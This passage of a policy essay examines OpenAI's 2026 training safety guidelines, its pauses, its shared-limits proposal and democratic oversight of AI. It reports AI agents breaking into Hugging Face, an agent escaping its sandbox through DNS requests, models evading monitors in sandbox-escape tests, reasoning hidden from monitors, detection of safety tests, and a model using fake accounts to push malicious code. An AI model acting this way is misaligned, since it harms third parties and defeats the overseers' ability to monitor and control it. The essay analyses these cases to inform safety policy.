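Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method transfers easily to advanced AI. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and they miss risks if they draw it too tightly. They then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions and for its intended use, usually leaving deliberate attacks aside. Both steps become awkward in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. A boundary drawn around the sandbox would have left out the company the agents attacked, and the system itself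 carried out the attack, although engineers normally assume that attackers are outside the system.

### From deployment to training

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should release a superintelligent system that they could not "robustly align and control". That rule would have let a company train a superintelligence, keep it in-house and study it. Altman's condition applies to training itself, and according to press accounts it covers AI models in general, not only superintelligent ones. The July break-in shows the reason for the change, since the harm came from an internal test.

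The change is smaller than it looks, because Altman's speech extended to a general principle a rule OpenAI already had for its most dangerous models and a practice it had recently adopted. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Below that threshold, the main check came at deployment. By August 2026, however, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it validated safeguards.

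### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September, five days after the speech, OpenAI published its guidelines on *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases. Altman had told the Council that nobody should train without a strong case, but OpenAI's guidelines called safety cases "an aspirational north star".

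The documentation requirement also mentions reinforcement learning but not *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which developers teach a model to predict huge amounts of text and other data. This omission makes some sense, because models learn to act as agents and to exploit flaws in their tasks largely during reinforcement learning, but Altman spoke of training in general.

The fullest press account of the details is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover three layers of protection:

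- **Alignment training.** Software and people review the training data, and agents look for flawed tasks that a model could win by cheating. Staff also track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour to them.
- **Containment.** Staff harden both the sandbox and the research computers that host it, and testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses. OpenAI stores the agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened.
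- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known types of misbehaviour at a high rate. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause is probably the best of these rules because it makes stopping the default. A manager under deadline pressure only has to respond to the alarm, rather than decide to halt the run. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs at once if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

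After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to vary or rerun parts of the training to find the cause. OpenAI commits to publishing the conclusions and to telling affected third parties as soon as possible. The company was reportedly still introducing these practices internally when it published them.

### The November rules

On 18 November OpenAI also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can also halt a research job's output within 35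 seconds of an order.

At the July attack's average pace of one action every 25 seconds, a 35-second stop would have let the agents take only one or two more actions after the order. But the attack went on for five days, and the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. A fast stop helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, so the case for control depends more on monitoring than on how quickly the agents can be stopped.

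The September guidelines describe the argument a training team has to make, and the November rules supply some of the evidence for it. An offline training environment is easier to defend in writing than a connected one because a reviewer can check the connections without judging the model's intentions.

### Who can reject the case

OpenAI's own staff judge the case. An employee who did not help write it looks for flaws and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case. According to 卜, they include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run also answers for its safety in performance reviews.

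Individual vetoes improve on the Preparedness Framework, under which an internal advisory group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. One worried executive can now stop a run that everyone else wants. But all the veto holders work for the company whose progress they would delay, and two of the three listed posts are on the research side.

Outsiders can examine OpenAI's work but cannot veto it. The guidelines let internal oversight bodies, such as the safety and security committee, see the documents and give auditors enough access to check them. Wallstreetcn reported on 23 September that OpenAI would let third parties assess safety while it trains and develops models. In November the company invited researchers from Cathedral Systems to join a security exercise, but EconoTimes notes that the announcement did not mention testing whether a model could stay under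 human control.

Other arrangements leave the same gap. Technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that provides for outside assessment and for oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Vellante's *The AI control gap* (2026) notes that the accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access or penalties. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, tests models before release, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

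Anthropic has gone further than most in letting outsiders examine its systems. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR would get nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and it gave up any veto over METR's published risk analyses (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR can therefore tell the public that a case is weak, but Anthropic still decides whether training continues.

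### How strong a case developers can make now

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not try. Recent evidence bears on all three arguments, and the first holds up best.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and came before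 METR had wider access. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

This falls short of an extremely strong case. It also won't hold indefinitely, because each more capable model weakens the argument that models are too limited to do much harm.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

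The argument from safeguards is getting harder to make. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

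One test measured how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down where a monitor could read it. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

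In another test, researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result shows that a monitor that once caught most attempts can become much less reliable within a few model generations, though it does not mean that Mythos 5.2 would escape from a well-defended system.

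Evidence that a model would not try to cause harm comes mostly from its good behavior in tests, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI has found the same tendency, which it calls "eval-awareness", in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

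A test can be much less informative if the model recognises it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave when nobody is watching, and that a test would expose such a model nine times out of ten. If the test finds no misbehaviour, that chance falls to about 1%. But if the model would recognise the test 96% of the time, and behave well whenever it did, the chance falls only to 9.7%.

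Safety tests can still be informative when a model considers whether it is being tested, because it may decide that it is not, or behave the same either way. Developers can also run a test thousands of times, and the runs in which the model suspects nothing are informative if they resemble the situations that matter. But doubt about whether models recognize tests already affects how experts interpret results. During an AISI evaluation, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Anyone citing the improvement in a safety case would have to settle that question first.

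AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI also seems to see monitoring as the weak point. On 30 November it proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough to pass.

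## The pledge to slow down

Altman told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and then, "We will do so in the future," as Stanciuc reports. This was his most checkable promise about OpenAI's own conduct. Anyone can compare the claim about the past with OpenAI's record, but the promise about the future is much harder to test because Altman gave no trigger, minimum length or date. He also did not say whether he meant training, internal use or release, or who outside OpenAI would confirm that anything had stopped. As worded, the company could keep the promise by delaying one training run by a few hours.

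OpenAI had published a fuller version of the pledge two weeks earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". This version specifies when OpenAI would act and covers both development and deployment, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable. Lehane also cited the Preparedness Framework as requiring such a stop, and OpenAI was then rewriting that policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because OpenAI can change the conditions on its own, its commitment is weaker than one it could change only with someone else's consent.

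### The slowdowns before the speech

OpenAI had slowed some of its work that summer. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff extended monitoring and attacked their own research systems to find weak points. The pause was already over when OpenAI announced it, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold with no start date, while smaller runs continued. Fortune (2026) described a pause in "some aspects"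 of training.

The other slowdown concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

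The delay was short. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical, said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and judged the new safeguards ready. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the first warning. Unless OpenAI discloses its original schedule, outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay and how much was ordinary launch preparation.

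Altman may also have had older cases in mind. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing possible misuse, and in July 2025 it postponed an open model for more safety tests. In both cases the company delayed the release of a model it had already built. The pauses of summer 2026 fit his words better because they slowed development, and he told the Council that the danger arises during development.

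His claim about the past is therefore true, though these slowdowns were partial and lasted weeks. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced alongside them may slow work for longer. The company estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer with that overhead would have about 17% less capacity for the monitored work for as long as the monitoring continued.

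### The pause Altman did not mention

A much bigger pause was under way as Altman spoke. On 20 September an agent in training, whose task was to look up information, escaped its sandbox through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. The sandbox blocked ordinary internet traffic but did not filter DNS requests well enough. After failing to contact a search engine directly, the agent used these requests to reach a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 gives the fullest account of the escape in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

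OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was much faster than the five days it took in July. The agent escaped even though its training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI said it would abandon the run and start a new one with more alignment training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the resulting pause from 20 September to 1 October. The pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and internal runs in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the service that sells other companies access to OpenAI's models continued as normal.

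The public learned of the pause on Friday 25 September, two days after the speech. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of other incidents, in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. That timing probably refers to the announcement, since OpenAI says the pause began five days earlier. The headline is also imprecise in linking the pause to the government websites, since Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to the research model that gained limited internet access.

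No press account of the speech, including IT之家's long summary, has Altman mentioning the pause. If OpenAI's dates are right, the company was on the fourth day of a slowdown when he told the Council that it had slowed down before and would do so again. He may have had good reasons not to mention it, such as an unfinished investigation or a hole that engineers had not yet closed everywhere. But the pause was the best available evidence for his pledge, and the Council learned of it only when the public did, although he asked for fast, accurate incident reporting in the same speech.

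### What happened after the pledge

Condon reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. This added a condition for restarting, though OpenAI again judged whether it had met it.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If the pause ended on 1 October, the public found out about three weeks later. Some work may have restarted later than the rest, which would explain part of the gap.

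| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and product work | 18 August, after it ended |
| Astra, from 7 August | Work that did not meet stricter security rules | Work that did | 7 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use with tools | ChatGPT and outside access | 25 September, five days in |

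OpenAI evidently remained among the leading AI developers after its 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that on 18 October the company's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By mid-November the company had a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on 17 November that Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

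OpenAI does not appear to have announced another pause by early December. The pledge remains largely untested, because the only full pause in effect since the speech was already under way when Altman spoke. The ban on live internet access during frontier training, which came out of that pause, is still in force. It is a better sign of good faith than the pledge because it restricts OpenAI's work every day and may well slow some research.

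### Why slowing down alone is hard

A developer that pauses bears the losses itself, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else. In a simple game that shows the difficulty, OpenAI and one rival each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is OpenAI's payoff and the second is the rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
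|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **OpenAI races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows, OpenAI gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, OpenAI gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, a promise to slow down benefits the competitor, and a sensible competitor would keep racing.

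Developers may not see the choice that way, however. Suppose each believes that winning the race with poor safeguards is so dangerous that it is worth only 2, not 4. Slowing is now the best reply to a rival that slows, while racing is still the best reply to one that races. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing pays 3*q* on average and racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Slowing is better when

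3*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* > 1/2.

A developer in this position would hold back if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. A credible pledge could matter a great deal because it would raise the rival's estimate of *q*. OpenAI's two-week pause became public only after it had ended. A pause like that has much less effect, because rivals can't match it while it lasts.

Some evidence suggests that developers fear the race as well as want to win it. Altman told staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Kahn reports that Pachocki wrote the same month that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars were in place. Pachocki also thought that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring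 well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when cars slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He added that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow. Race stewards can see every car and punish a driver who breaks the rule, but AI developers, several of them in China, mostly learn about each other's training from announcements.

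On METR's trend, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so stopping for 11 days would forgo a tenth of a doubling, or a gain of about 7%. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because other research continued and staff used the time for security work that the company needed anyway.

### How little time a lone delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay than either of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months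 ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, modelled how Anthropic's six-week delay would affect the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was a postponement of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of Anthropic's delay. The estimate was published alongside the group's wider response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It is plausible because rivals keep training, and Anthropic itself continues smaller-scale research that can improve the postponed model.

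By the same proportion, OpenAI's 25 days of paused training that summer and autumn would give the world one to two days. The comparison is rough because OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning while Anthropic postponed pretraining, and because the effect depends on how close each company is to the front. But even if the estimate were five times too low, Anthropic's six weeks would give the world only 10 to 15 days, in which legislators could do very little.

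The estimate is a much weaker objection to short pauses meant to fix a particular problem. OpenAI needed to close a hole in a sandbox, and 11 days may have been enough, whatever its rivals did. A pause by one company can make its own training safer, but it can hardly give institutions the time to catch up with AI that they would need to address Altman's warning about the speed of progress.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

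OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that all frontier developers would share. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Altman and Brockman said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and argued that without common rules, careful developers would fall behind.

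The proposal includes both a rising limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people and safeguard checks at successive capability thresholds. The first check is on monitoring. AISI found that models are getting harder to monitor, so a serious version of this check might soon constrain AI development.

The proposal needs a way to tell when a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI suggested using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers split a text into *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

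perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all tokens).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", although, unlike with IQ, a lower score is better.

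Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded for the company on 4 December by publishing its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to offset. The most tangible result of the proposal so far is probably that two fierce competitors published figures they normally keep private.

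Kaplan explains that loss describes a model after pretraining and does not depend on reinforcement learning. That makes it a fairly stable measure, but a company could stay within a loss limit and still build a much more dangerous agent by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and in the same way, because harder text raises the loss.

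Perplexity also does not measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still far worse at most other things. Perplexity scores can rank models against each other, but someone would still have to work out which score means the gap is too large.

Altman and Brockman left the first limit open, and Constantin notes that they also did not say who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes has a point, because a limit that has no number and may rise later cannot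 stop anyone today. Still, the proposal improves on the pledge to the Council in one respect, because it names the kind of evidence that should decide whether a developer may continue, which the pledge did not do.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that adopt shared limits face a legal risk that a company pausing alone mostly avoids. On 18 September, five days before the speech, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

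The main US law on the subject, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to produce less or release a product later generally does not break this law, but competitors who agree to hold back their products might, because customers could end up with worse products at higher prices. Altman's word "unilaterally" therefore describes the legally safer kind of slowdown, though it is not known whether he chose it for that reason.

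The subscribers' case looks hard to win on public statements alone, because US courts normally require evidence of an agreement, and several executives can support the same policy without agreeing to act together. Evidence of private talks about a joint pause would help the subscribers more. Altman's remarks to his staff about coordinating with rivals show that he had considered such a pause, but not that anyone agreed to it.

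Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. He is right about much of it, since any company can pause its own training, publish its loss curve or report an incident without its rivals' consent. Pachocki's version of the proposal also limits the antitrust risk, because each developer would adopt the common limits individually. A binding agreement among companies to cap the abilities of their products would be much riskier without government backing.

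Regulators could offer companies guidance without a formal exemption from antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Companies can already describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which then says whether it currently intends to challenge it.

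### Too weak, or a mistake

Lifland makes the best case that the pledge is too weak. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The United States does not lead China by many years, so American companies cannot secure that time alone, or even together. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

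On this view, Altman offered the Council far too little. A company that thought people might lose control of the future would need to support a stop lasting years, but OpenAI's own pauses had lasted days or weeks. The weakness in Lifland's plan is that it depends on a deal that neither government has shown much interest in. A long American pause would also be damaging if the negotiations failed.

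Opponents of slowing base their argument on the same narrow lead. President Trump said in the week of the speech that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, Condon reported. A six-week pause would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a year-long pause would use up all of it. If only the careful developers stop, a less careful one may end up with the world's most capable AI. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

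Altman made a version of this argument in 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were joining in, so a stop would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. All of those reasons still apply. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. That is a considerable change, although they still wanted to keep building smarter AI.

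The opponents' best argument may be that a lone pause could weaken defence. According to Lehane, Brockman describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the strongest AI can help people repair critical systems before powerful offensive abilities become widespread. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so every week that defenders have it and attackers have nothing comparable is valuable. A lone pause could waste part of that window if attackers' tools kept improving while defenders' tools did not.

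This is a stronger argument for giving defenders the models that already exist than for training the next one at full speed. A developer can keep patching software with a finished model while it works out whether it can control a bigger one. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August, when it kept many Astra workloads on hold but moved safety and alignment work to the front of the queue for its new, more secure systems. The argument for full speed becomes much stronger if a rival is about to overtake the developer, because the finished model may then be too weak to defend anything. That seems unlikely during a short pause by a developer near the front. Lifland wants a slowdown lasting years, and the risk of being overtaken is the main reason he thinks China would have to slow down as well.

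## Concentrated power and democratic oversight

OpenAI decided for itself when each of its pauses began and ended, but Altman told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". This was his remedy for concentrated power, the danger that one person, company or country could use the strongest models "to impose their worldview on everyone else", as Stanciuc quotes him.

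Altman had been giving versions of this warning all year. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he argued for democratising AI to avoid dangerous centralisation, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He returned to the subject in August, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. The Council had already heard the remedy from Anthropic's Jack Clark (2023), who said in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors".

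### How AI could concentrate power

In the press accounts, Altman doesn't explain how a few people could come to dominate everyone else, but one mechanism is fairly simple. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. If AI could do most of those people's work, a government or company would need far fewer of them to cooperate, and a refusal would have much less effect.

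How dangerous this is depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. Leads in late 2026 were short, but recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead matter more. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead of a rival has an advantage of

2^(*L*/*d*).

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a three-month lead means a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as a rival's. If faster research cut the doubling time to 0.9 months, the same lead would mean a time horizon 10 times as long. This is only a rough calculation, since rivals can copy each other and a tenfold longer time horizon does not bring ten times the power. But it connects Altman's two dangers, because being ahead matters more when AI improves faster.

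An AI company could also impose a worldview in ways much less visible than seizing power. A chatbot needs default answers on contested subjects, and someone at the company has to choose them. Altman told the Council that OpenAI did not try to steer human judgement or values, and should not. No developer can fully meet that standard, because choosing which requests a model refuses or which facts it mentions first steers people a little. This influence matters more when it affects hundreds of millions of people in the same way.

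### The three principles

Altman offered three principles for avoiding this. All of them are easy to agree with, and none settles who should hold power over AI.

Altman said, in Open Magazine's wording, that "people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making". This principle would rule out handing the important choices to machines, but a company could satisfy it even if its chief executive made every decision alone. It therefore guards against loss of control more than against concentrated power.

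Altman also said that the gains from science and economic growth should serve people. That could mean lower prices, public ownership, new taxes or better medicine, and the press accounts do not report him choosing among them. The choice matters because cheap AI services could make nearly everyone better off while most of the wealth still went to a few shareholders.

The remaining principle was that technology should empower individuals, "giving people more power over their own lives", in a phrase quoted by ABC News. OpenAI can cite its products as an example, since a person with a capable model can write software or understand a contract without hiring anyone. But ChatGPT subscribers have no say in what OpenAI trains next, and OpenAI can change the model or close their accounts.

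### Four powers a public body could hold

*Democratic oversight* means that governments answerable to their people make or review decisions about AI, instead of leaving them to companies. That can describe very different arrangements, depending on which powers the public body has:

- **To be informed.** Companies must tell it about their models, their safeguards and any serious incidents.
- **To test.** Its own staff, or assessors it trusts, can examine a model and do not have to rely on the developer's account.
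- **To set conditions.** It can require particular safeguards and punish companies that ignore them.
- **To block.** It can stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.

A public body can have some of these powers without the others. If it can only receive reports, it may know that a model is dangerous but be able to do no more than publish a warning. A body that can block a model but not test it has to rely on the company's word or guess.

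Altman asked for governments to be informed through fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities. He also wanted common ways to measure capabilities and verify compliance, which implies testing, though the press accounts do not report him saying who should do it. The standards he proposed would cover whether safeguards are adequate, and governments could write those standards into law, so he accepted that public bodies may set conditions.

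Altman wanted developers to make a safety case before training, but he did not ask for a power to block or propose that a government judge the case. According to ABC News, he said that the most important decisions must be "shaped through democratic processes and by governments accountable to the people". This wording would allow governments to shape a decision without making it, and the word "alone" would allow the San Francisco labs a share in it.

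### The June blueprint

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI set out what it wanted from the US government in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models and helps set standards. OpenAI wrote that no single lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI.

The plan would keep the government fairly well informed. Developers would publish their safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents involving deployed models. Limiting reports to deployed models left a large gap, and would probably have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face five weeks later, which came from an internal test. The plan does include regular outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, but these periodic checks would not alert anyone to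 an attack in progress.

Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, the law would require it to test the most capable models before public release, within a fixed time. If CAISI ran late for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government could therefore weaken oversight by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI also asked for CAISI to have permanent funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers, which would make delays less likely.

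Under the plan, CAISI would recommend mitigations, "not … approve or block deployments", and the developer would have to disclose the findings and how it responded. OpenAI also wrote in its newsletter, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, that developers should remain responsible for deployment decisions. A company could therefore release a model against CAISI's advice as long as it disclosed that it had done so. The main restraints on such a company would be bad publicity, liability for severe harm and penalties for breaking other rules.

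A serious argument for withholding the veto is that the veto would itself concentrate power. A president who could block any model could favour friendly companies or punish one whose chatbot criticised him. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who liked the plan because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without secrecy, would be less likely to turn into a licensing system.

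But thezvi also expects that if an evaluation comes back "flashing red", the executive branch will step in whether or not Congress has given it the authority. The Commerce Department supported his prediction later that month when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models. A legal power to block, with published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, might well concentrate less power than an improvised one.

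### Overriding the states

OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal system was in place. It called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states develop rules that Congress then adopts nationally. The federal rules would start from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still legislate on other AI matters, such as protecting children.

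The case for one national rule is that a model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, and that one federal agency can get experts and classified data that fifty states cannot. But a national rule would put all the enforcement in one place. thezvi worries that Congress would dilute state laws that were already weak, that the federal government might not enforce the result or might enforce it selectively, and that Congress might never return to the subject. He still considers the blueprint a serious starting point.

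His worry seems justified when the White House opposes most restraints. State laws give voters another way to regulate AI when their national government does nothing. If Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed, developers would face somewhat less uniform rules, but voters could still act through their states.

### What changed by September

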